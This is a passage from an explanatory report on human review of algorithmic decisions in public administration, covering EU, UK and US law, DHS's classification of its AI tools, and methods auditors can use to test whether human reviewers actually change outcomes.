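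The court mainly worried that a narrower reading would leave people without protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the logic of its score. The bank would have had to explain its own decision if that was automated, but it generally would not have known how SCHUFA arrived at the score. The welfare claimant had the same problem, because the manager who made the decision did not know how the score worked, and the builder who did know had decided nothing about her.

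The involvement of a second organisation, the bank, did not exempt the score from Article 22. The court asked how strongly the bank relied on the score, not whether a bank employee had looked at it. If courts apply the same test to public bodies, the Polish job centres would find it hard to show that their clerks made the decisions, because the clerks almost never changed a profile. Allegheny County would have a stronger case, because its staff often overrode even the strongest label.

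The ruling's reach is less clear. It fits best when one organisation sells or sends scores to another that nearly always follows them. When the score's builder and the caseworker work for the same office, there is only one controller, and a court might ask only whether the final decision was automated. The ruling also interprets the GDPR, not the police directive, although the two use similar words. It does not ban scoring, since a law can authorise an automated decision, but the CJEU held that such a law must give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and challenge the decision.

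### Oversight duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of the AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The builder must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties come close to requiring that anyone who could be blamed for the system's errors has enough control to prevent them.

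The Act generally requires at least two qualified people to separately confirm any match made by a system that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate. The exception therefore covers many of the public bodies most likely to use the technology.

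The high-risk list includes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits and several uses in policing and migration. A listed system can be exempt if it does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it only does preparatory work. Systems that profile people are never exempt, so the welfare office could not claim the exemption. A burglary map may not be on the list, because the policing entries mainly concern assessments of people and evidence.

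These duties do not yet apply, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that these uses include law enforcement. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028. If a high-risk system is already in use when the duties start, they apply only once its design changes significantly. However, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A welfare office could therefore keep an unchanged model for two years and eight months after the duties start without meeting them.

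The same regulation weakened an existing duty on training. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge. An agency could comply by running a course that leaves an intermediary unable to interpret a score.

One rule in the AI Act that depends on the human role has applied since February 2025. It bans systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. It permits systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, but only if that assessment already rested on objective facts linked to the crime before the system produced a score.

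### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR and defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider how far profiling led to the decision, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft notes. The Act lets the government specify in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement, but doesn't itself set a minimum time or a list of tasks.

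The welfare office would probably have trouble passing this test. Profiling produced the suspicion, and the people involved added only that nobody answered the door. The office could argue that the manager made a real choice by ordering a visit before suspending the payment, but this is less convincing because the manager had not read the claimant's file.

The test matters partly because the Act also relaxed the rules on fully automated decisions. Organisations may now fully automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data. When they do, they must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. An office that can show meaningful human involvement avoids these duties, so it has an incentive to overstate its reviewers' role.

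Similar rules apply to the police, but they can withhold these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. Someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, and their involvement must be meaningful. The person affected may know nothing about it, so the quality of the reconsideration depends almost entirely on the force.

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI (London's public-sector innovation office) and the law firm Shoosmiths, distinguishes two legal functions of human review. Review can determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, and it can be a duty in its own right under other parts of data protection law. An office that is not covered by the rules on automated decisions may therefore still have to provide a review and explain its use of the model. LOTI argues that the review must be timely and competent. Most of the main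 data protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 were in force by February 2026, according to a guide of the same name for businesses in Northern Ireland.

### The "principal basis" test in the United States

The main US federal rule is in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Under it, an AI use is "high-impact" when the output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This applies whether or not a person took part in the decision. The memorandum binds federal agencies, so it does not cover a local police department that acts on a federal tip.

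OMB presumes that certain uses of AI are high-impact. In law enforcement, they include crime forecasts, risk assessments of individuals, facial recognition and the tracking of vehicles in public over time. The list also includes risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter or stay in the country. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons where the law allows.

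For a high-impact use, the agency must test the tool before using it and assess its likely effects, and an employee who did not help develop the tool must review that assessment. The person who accepts the risk must sign for it. The agency must also train the people who operate the tool and, where appropriate, give those affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal. If it can't meet these requirements, it must stop using the tool unless the chief AI officer grants a waiver.

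In the memorandum, OMB states that a use of AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. But it accepts in a footnote that AI can be part of the process in one of the listed areas without its output being a principal basis for the agency's action. A reviewer's presence therefore isn't enough to exempt a tool from the rules for high-impact uses. The agency has to show that the decision is based mainly on something else.

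### The dispute over DHS's tools

In the inventory of AI uses that DHS published in January 2026, FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 active uses that DHS classed as high-impact and 46 that it presumed to be high-impact but determined were not. For most of the 46, DHS's reason was that the technology supported a decision without being the principal basis for it.

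DHS relied more directly on human review in its previous inventory, from December 2024, when a similar "principal basis" test applied. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* discusses a border system in that inventory that distinguished people from animals and vehicles. DHS decided that the system did not affect rights because a CBP agent reviewed its output before making a decision. In its later inventory, DHS gave a related reason for a surveillance tower with the same function, writing that the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item".

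DHS based its classification of ELITE, ICE's map of potential deportation targets, on a different argument. It wrote that the tool's "outputs are limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on individuals. On this view, ICE has already decided whom to look for, and the tool only finds a current address. But Hendrix (2026) points out in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* that DHS, in the same inventory, described ELITE as a way to "extract accurate addresses and build usable enforcement leads", and a lead is usually a reason to go somewhere.

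DHS's reasoning has some merit. Treating every search tool in a law enforcement office as high-impact would take a lot of effort, even for tools that play no part in determining a decision, and OMB's footnote allows for this. An address is a minor part of the decision to arrest someone who already has a final deportation order. But agents also use ELITE to choose where to carry out sweeps, according to sworn testimony in Oregon cited by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). If ICE picks an apartment complex because of the tool's addresses, those addresses are much closer to being a principal basis for the decision. DHS may therefore have classified the tool correctly for individual arrests but wrongly for sweeps.

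Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that people cannot review an AI output independently of its influence. By the time an agent sees an alert from a surveillance tower, the system has already filtered out everything it did not flag, and the agent can't watch the whole border to check. The alert therefore determines where armed officers go, and merely encountering them can significantly affect a migrant's rights.

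This argument is persuasive about the decision to dispatch officers but weaker about what they do when they arrive. An agent who finds a rancher and leaves has not made an arrest based on the alert. Much of the disagreement arises because DHS looks at the final decision about a person, while Froude also counts the operational decision to send staff. The memorandum partly supports Froude because it covers "decisions or actions", but it applies to sending a patrol only if doing so has a significant effect on rights or safety.

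Just Security argues from the wording that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor, and that a decision can have several. DHS sometimes seems to address a different test from the one OMB set. In its entry for a social media search tool, it wrote that the output is "not solely used for action or decision making". That would help DHS under a European test of whether a decision was solely automated, but it does little to show whether the output was one of the main reasons for a decision.

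DHS classified both the facial recognition app Mobile Fortify and the Hurricane Score, which rated how likely people on supervision were to abscond, as high-impact. Froude therefore overstates the case in claiming that DHS has declined to classify its immigration enforcement tools this way. But the label didn't guarantee protection. In January 2026, ICE was already using Mobile Fortify but had not finished the impact assessment, set up a fail-safe or created a way to appeal.

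Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements or stop using the tools. When DHS published its update in July, it had filled in most of the missing information. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), DHS had also reclassified a CBP identity app for travellers as not high-impact without giving a reason, and had deleted the earlier entries on how it managed the risks. DHS did give a reason for reclassifying a visa database in the same way, saying that officers use it as an advanced search function. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, told FedScoop that every downgrade should at minimum have a written justification.

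The downgrades illustrate Green's concern about legitimacy. When DHS decides that people, not the tool, make the decision, it no longer has to meet OMB's requirements to train those people, provide an appeal or have someone sign for the risk. By claiming that people are in control, DHS is therefore exempt from some of the rules that would help make the claim true. Mackler (2026) notes in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* that agencies such as DHS largely decide for themselves how much scrutiny their systems receive.

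### Assigning responsibility in advance

A public body can establish who answers for a decision without waiting for a court to rule. It can name the person with authority over each choice, require that person to give reasons, and decide who can stop the process. The table shows one way the welfare office could do this.

| Choice | Who decides | Reason to record | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
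| Use low water use as a warning sign | Head of the benefits department | Evidence that it indicates a move, and known exceptions such as hospital stays | The department head can suspend the model |
| Send a case forward | Intermediary | What the file contains for and against the score | The intermediary can hold a case until someone has read the file |
| Suspend a payment | Manager | Facts other than the score | The manager or an appeals officer can restart payment the same day |
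| Report on a visit | Officer | What the officer saw and whom they asked | The officer can report an unanswered door without triggering a suspension |

Naming who has authority is most useful for choices that otherwise seem to be nobody's responsibility, such as adding a variable or changing a threshold. In the original case, the builder decided what counted as low water use without anyone's approval. At the federal level, OMB similarly requires someone to sign to accept the risk of a high-impact tool. A signature alone can become a formality, but the person who signs can't later claim that someone else made the choice.

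Officials should give the person affected their reasons when they act on a model's advice as well as when they reject it. US immigration authorities use a tool that flags asylum applications for extra scrutiny, but Mackler reports that they do not tell applicants about the flag, and that officers need special authorisation before raising AI-derived findings in an interview. An officer may therefore know the reason for a question and not be allowed to tell the applicant. In the welfare office, a letter that mentioned low water use would have let the claimant explain her absence in a single phone call.

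The intermediary needs to be able to hold a case without asking permission, and someone more senior needs to be able to suspend the model when the same mistake keeps appearing. An office that handles rent payments could also continue them by default, and stop one only if the manager has recorded a fact other than the model's score. Some people who had moved away would then receive money for longer. The office might reasonably accept that, while a child-protection agency might choose a different default for a report of danger.

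Mackler argues that human review needs documented standards and accountability when officials fail to meet them. Holding officials accountable is fair only if they can meet the standards. An intermediary who is given six minutes per file can't read every file if each takes ten minutes to read. The office would have to hire more staff or send fewer cases for review, and until it did, it should not tell claimants that someone had reviewed their file.

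## Testing whether the human step changes anything

An office that tells claimants a person has reviewed their file should be able to show that the review can change the result. An auditor can test this by comparing what happened with what would have happened if every recommendation had been carried out unchanged. This requires a record of each case and a way to find out about the cases the intermediary stopped.

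### What to record

Suppose the welfare office's model flags another claimant with low water use, and the intermediary sends the case forward. A complete record might look like this:

| Item | Example entry | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Output as displayed | Score of 84 out of 100, in red, no reasons given | Whether the screen was wrong or misleading |
| Model version | Version 3, threshold of 80 | Whether a change in decisions came from the staff or the model |
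| Other information seen | Claimant's file, open for four minutes | What the intermediary could have known |
| What the intermediary removed or added | Left out the score, added that the claimant works nights | Which parts of the instruction came from the model |
| Reason | Low water use, and no recent contact with the claimant | Whether the reason was a good one |
| Who authorised action | Benefits manager, 2.15 p.m. | Whether that person had the authority |
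| What the recipient was told | "Visit after 4 p.m. and ask about the address. Do not suspend the payment." | Whether doubts and limits reached the officer |
| Outcome | Claimant at home, address correct | Whether the recommendation was right |

The software should automatically save as much of this as possible, whether staff accept or reject a recommendation, so that neither choice takes more work. It has to save the output exactly as it appeared, because a later recalculation may give a different number. Researchers could study how staff in Allegheny County handled faulty scores only because they had both the displayed scores and the recalculated ones.

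An instruction that did not start with a recommendation needs its own entry in the record. Without one, an auditor at the Dutch police station could not have seen that the intelligence officers had replaced the forecasts. Even a full record can show only that a file was open for four minutes, not that anyone read it.

The auditor should also define what counts as a wrong recommendation before looking at the outcomes. In the welfare office, a flag is wrong if the claimant still lives at the address. For burglary forecasts, the auditor would compare how often burglaries follow the forecasts that the intermediary stopped and those that went forward, because one evening without a burglary doesn't make a forecast wrong.

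### Four measures

In a hypothetical office, a model makes 1,000 recommendations, 200 of which are wrong. The intermediary stops 100 of them and forwards the rest unchanged.

| | Sound | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarded | 760 | 140 | 900 |
| Stopped | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| All | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Four measures describe what the intermediary did.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
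| Override rate | Recommendations stopped or changed ÷ all recommendations | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% |
| Share of wrong recommendations stopped | Wrong ones stopped ÷ all wrong ones | 60 ÷ 200 = 30% |
| Share of sound recommendations stopped by mistake | Sound ones stopped ÷ all sound ones | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |
| Share of instructions originating with the intermediary | Instructions with no recommendation behind them ÷ all instructions | 0 ÷ 900 = 0% |

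The intermediary raises the share of sound instructions from 80% to 84.4% (760 of 900). Stopping 100 recommendations at random would, on average, remove 20 wrong ones and 80 sound ones, leaving 720 sound ones out of 900, which is still 80%. The improvement therefore comes from choosing well which recommendations to stop.

A reviewer who stopped 100 recommendations at random would almost never catch 60 wrong ones. In a small office, luck is a more plausible explanation for a good result. A reviewer who stops ten at random will catch four or more wrong ones about one time in eight, so an auditor should not praise a reviewer for such a result.

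The value of the improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The intermediary spared 60 people a needless visit but missed 40 real cases. If missing a real case does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a needless visit, the office would have done better to forward everything.

### Why an override rate proves nothing by itself

An override rate of 10% is compatible with very different results. If 800 of 1,000 recommendations were sound and an intermediary stopped 100, the sound share of those forwarded would be 88.9% if all 100 were wrong and 77.8% if all 100 were sound. The lower figure is worse than the 80% that would result from having no intermediary.

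Real override rates are just as hard to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, cites the audit in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It comments that the rate may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about how independent the officers' judgement was.

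In the Australian state of Queensland, roadside cameras photograph drivers, and software looks for phones and unfastened seatbelts. The supplier's employees check whatever the software flags and pass possible offences to the state revenue office, where two more people review them. In 2024, people rejected about as large a share of the software's flags as the Spanish police accept of their algorithmic recommendations. The Queensland figures come from the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025).

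| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the software | 208.4 million | |
| Reviewed by the supplier's employees | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Reviewed by the revenue office | 137,000 | About 5% |
| Fines issued, including some later withdrawn | 114,000 | About 83% |

The supplier's employees thus rejected roughly 95% of the pictures they saw, partly because the software passes on many doubtful ones while its accuracy is improving. The revenue office rejected about 17%, probably because the supplier's employees had already removed most of the bad ones. An auditor who ranked these groups by override rate would mostly be ranking the quality of the pictures they received, rather than how independently they judged them.

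### Adding the intermediary's own instructions

Now suppose the intermediary in the invented office also sends 150 instructions that the model did not recommend. This brings the total to 1,050 instructions, 14.3% of which originate with the intermediary. The overall result depends on how good these additions are.

| Sound instructions among the 150 | Sound instructions among all 1,050 | Share sound |
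|---|---|---|
| 60 | 820 | 78.1% |
| 90 | 850 | 81.0% |
| 135 | 895 | 85.2% |

At least 80 of the 150 additions have to be sound to keep the overall share at the model's original 80%. In the first row, the additions bring the share below that, even though the intermediary's screening helped. An auditor who saw only the overall figure might conclude that the office should remove the intermediary. The office could instead let the intermediary keep stopping recommendations and require a supervisor's agreement for additions.

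Totals can hide the screening altogether. An auditor who sees 1,050 instructions from 1,000 recommendations might think the intermediary stopped nothing. Acceptance rates can be misleading in a similar way. In the PRECOBS pilot, the headline figure included alerts that operators had written themselves.

A fair test also compares the intermediary's additions with the recommendations the model would make next. If staff have time for 150 more instructions, the office could lower the threshold and use the model's next 150 recommendations, which will usually be weaker than its first 1,000. If 75 of those would be sound, an intermediary who gets 90 of 150 right is the better source, even though 60% is well below the model's usual 80%.

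### Following up the cases that went no further

The example assumes that the auditor knows which recommendations were wrong. Most offices learn outcomes only for the recommendations they acted on. This office would find that 84.4% of the forwarded recommendations were sound, but it would find the same if the model had been right 84.4% of the time and the intermediary had stopped 100 at random. The auditor can't tell these situations apart without looking at the stopped cases.

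The remedy is to follow up a random sample of the cases that the intermediary stopped. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests sampling decision logs at a defined rate, such as 10%, and including different types of outcome. A simple 10% sample of the 1,000 cases would contain only about ten stopped cases, which is too few to learn much from.

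The auditor would do better to draw 50 of the 100 stopped cases at random and check whether each recommendation was right. If 30 were wrong, the auditor can be fairly confident that between 50 and 70 of all 100 were. The auditor could then check 50 forwarded cases as well, but combining the two samples without weighting them would overstate the model's error rate. About 38 of the 100 sampled recommendations would be wrong, although the model is wrong only 20% of the time, because stopped cases make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the caseload.

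The auditor has to choose the sample at random, because an intermediary asked to suggest cases will suggest the ones they are sure about. Complaints are also a poor substitute, since a person whose case went no further has nothing to complain about and may not know there was a case.

Checking afterwards whether a decision was right can intrude on people. A welfare office can often settle a question about an address with a phone call, but a police force that rejected a face match cannot stop the person a week later to see who it was. It could ask a specialist to compare the two pictures again, but it would then have to keep images of people it had decided to leave alone. The force would need a legal basis and a short time limit for keeping them, and some forces may reasonably decide that what they would learn doesn't justify it.

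The EDPS points out that auditing a sample of decisions may uncover an error only after it has caused harm, and may miss errors in unsampled cases, especially if a system works badly for one group of people. It recommends samples that represent different groups, and more checks where the risk is high or the system's output is less certain.

### When patrols change what they are supposed to test

With crime forecasts, even the outcomes of forwarded cases are hard to interpret, because a patrol may prevent the crime it was sent to look for. Gerstner found that in the first PRECOBS pilot in Baden-Württemberg, another burglary followed nearby within the seven-day period in 25% of alerts. The other 75% were not necessarily false alarms, because the patrols may have prevented some burglaries. GPS data showed that police presence in the marked areas was on average 73% higher during alerts than at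 other times.

The evidence that extra patrols reduced burglaries is mixed. In the Karlsruhe force's area, larger increases in police presence went with fewer further burglaries. In Stuttgart, this link appeared in the patrol activity that officers recorded by hand but not in the GPS data. Without random assignment, Gerstner could not establish the cause. For offences that patrols discover themselves, such as drug possession, extra patrols can make a poor forecast look good by recording more offences.

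A force can avoid this problem by withholding a random share of the alerts that its intermediary has approved, as the police did in the second Baden-Württemberg pilot. To test the intermediary's rejections as well, the force has to include alerts that the intermediary wanted to stop in the random draw. It would withhold some alerts of each kind and count the burglaries that follow. If the intermediary judges alerts well, fewer burglaries should follow the alerts marked for rejection than the approved ones.

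Withholding a warning about a burglary is easier to defend than withholding one about a child in danger. When an agency can't withhold warnings, it should at least record whether anyone acted on them. In the first pilot, GPS data showed that police presence stayed the same or fell slightly after 6% of alerts. Those alerts provide little evidence about whether patrols work, because officers apparently made no extra patrols.

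### A second reviewer who has not seen the score

Many recommendations have no outcome that shows whether they were right. Whether a report of neglect deserved an investigation, for example, is partly a question of judgement, so an auditor may ask a second person to review the case. If the second reviewer has seen the score and the first decision, agreement is weak evidence that the decision was right, because both people may have followed the score or the second may have followed the first.

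The EDPS distinguishes between sequential review, in which the second person confirms or challenges the first decision, and parallel review, in which two people decide without knowing each other's answer. Sequential review is useful for catching slips in daily work, but parallel review is better for an audit. The auditor should also remove the score. The second reviewer should preferably come from another team, since close colleagues often share habits.

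Two reviewers can agree often by chance. If each forwards 90% of cases at random, both will forward 81% and both will stop 1%, so they will agree on 82% of cases without reading anything. The auditor has to compare the observed agreement with this baseline. An agreement rate of 91% is only halfway between the 82% expected by chance and perfect agreement.

The same method can measure the score's influence. The auditor gives the same files to two groups of reviewers but shows the score to only one group. If that group forwards many more of the high-scoring cases, the score is changing decisions. If the cases' outcomes are known, the auditor can then check whether it changes them for the better. The EDPS also suggests that, where there is time, reviewers record a decision before they see the score, to detect automation bias.

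The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already uses part of this approach. People who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment, and a model flags requests that may be fraudulent. According to DWP's public record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the staff who decide on flagged requests also receive a randomly chosen control group of requests. The staff see no risk rating and are not told that a case came from a model.

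DWP reports that the model is about three times more effective than random selection at identifying fraud risk. The comparison is a good test of the model because staff never saw the score, so their trust in it can't have produced the difference.

DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), is a weak test of the staff who review referrals, because it counts a referral as correct if the reviewer refused the payment. A reviewer who refused every request would therefore make the model look perfect. DWP also builds the model from past decisions on advances. If staff have tended to refuse honest people with unusual paperwork, the model may learn to select such people, and further refusals will be counted as correct referrals.

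The assessment found that the model flagged some age groups more often than 35- to 44-year-olds, although staff were less likely to refuse those requests. It also flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, and staff were about equally likely to refuse requests from either group. DWP decided to retrain the model. It also named human review as the most important safeguard, but did not publish a separate test of whether the reviewers were right. DWP could test this by giving a random sample of approved and refused requests to a second, blinded reviewer and comparing the results with those of appeals.

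Outsiders can't calculate how often DWP staff disagree with the anti-fraud model. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a DWP letter to MPs saying staff rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years. DWP withholds the number of requests the model handles, so those 7,000 could be nearly all of the flagged requests or a small part of them.

### Planted errors

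When errors are rare, even a large sample may contain hardly any, so the auditor can plant some. In the welfare office, the auditor could invent a claimant with a score of 91 and put a letter about a long hospital stay in the file. An intermediary who writes that the claimant "appears to have moved out" has probably not read the file.

Airport security has used the method for years in Threat Image Projection, where software adds fictional weapons or other threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments. Screeners learn at once whether they caught each one. The EDPS recommends the technique because it keeps people attentive and measures what they notice. It also cites a 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong.

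An auditor can plant errors to estimate directly what share of wrong recommendations the intermediary stops, because the auditor knows which ones are wrong. The estimate is imprecise if there are only a few planted errors. If the intermediary stops six out of 20, the best estimate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. The auditor also needs to check how many sound recommendations the intermediary stops by mistake, since someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

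Planted errors must resemble real ones. An officer who rejects a face match between a man of 20 and a man of 70 has shown only that they looked at the screen. The auditor could take mistakes the office has made before and change the details. Staff should know that the office plants errors, but not when. Managers should use the results to find out whether staff have enough time and information. If managers reprimand staff for missing an error, staff may start rejecting anything unusual.

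Someone also has to catch the planted cases that get through before anyone acts on them. Mishandling a fictional rent claim harms no claimant, but a fictional burglary alert could take a patrol away from a real call, and a planted face match could lead officers to stop an innocent person. In the checklist, the EDPS limits the use of planted cases to tests that don't adversely affect individuals or the operators' performance.

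### What regulators and auditors ask for

The checklist is the most detailed of the recent official documents on this subject. The EDPS published it in May 2026 so that EU institutions can assess themselves, and says that it is not a formal test of compliance. Besides sampling and planted errors, the list includes:

- recording and analysing every override
- measuring how many errors people detect and how often they override the system
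- recording how often reviewers agree with each other
- testing how staff decide without the system
- setting a maximum workload for each shift

Most of this fits the method above, but an office like the Dutch police station could record every override and still miss the instructions its staff wrote themselves, because those don't override a recommendation. It should also record what share of instructions came from the intermediary.

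Turning the override rate into a performance indicator, as the EDPS suggests, is also risky because staff who know that managers want a rate of 10% can reach it by rejecting easy cases. The EDPS reports that employees in Australia's Robodebt scheme were formally responsible for reviewing debt notices sent to benefit recipients, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because their targets favoured volume over accuracy. A log of that work could have shown a human step in every case. An auditor should therefore ask for the managers' targets as well as the log.

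A high override rate may also indicate a problem with the model. The EDPS says that an institution should not deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance in March 2026. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO tells organisations to record how a person was involved in a decision. That person must have real authority over the result, as under the EU guidelines, and must act before the decision takes effect.

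The ICO adds that ad hoc spot checks are not sufficient, because they leave some decisions unchecked. An office that reviews one claim in ten can't say that all ten had meaningful human involvement. An auditor can still use a sample to test how well the reviewers work.

According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the draft will inform a later statutory code and does not cover police work, which has separate ICO guidance. The ICO thinks current practice varies widely. In a government survey quoted in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations that use AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported, and none of the four measures can be calculated from them.

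Outside scrutiny doesn't always produce findings the public can check. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into concerns that DWP's model for advances discriminated by nationality. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it reported that it was satisfied with the safeguards and would take no further action. It relied partly on classified information, which it could not describe. DWP may have good reasons to hide from fraudsters what the model looks for, but publishing how often a second reviewer disagrees with the first wouldn't help them.

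The Queensland Audit Office found that the transport department had sensible controls for its cameras, including human reviews, quarterly meetings with the supplier and a way for drivers to contest a fine in court. However, the department had not yet assessed whether these controls were complete and effective, and it had not carried out a full ethical risk assessment.

The department also audits the software weekly to check that its results are consistent with human assessments. These audits treat the human assessment as correct, so they can reveal a fault in the software but not a mistake the reviewers share. The department could test the reviewers by mixing a random sample of the roughly 2.6 million assessments that went no further than the supplier with some that went further, and having people reassess them without knowing what the supplier's employees decided.
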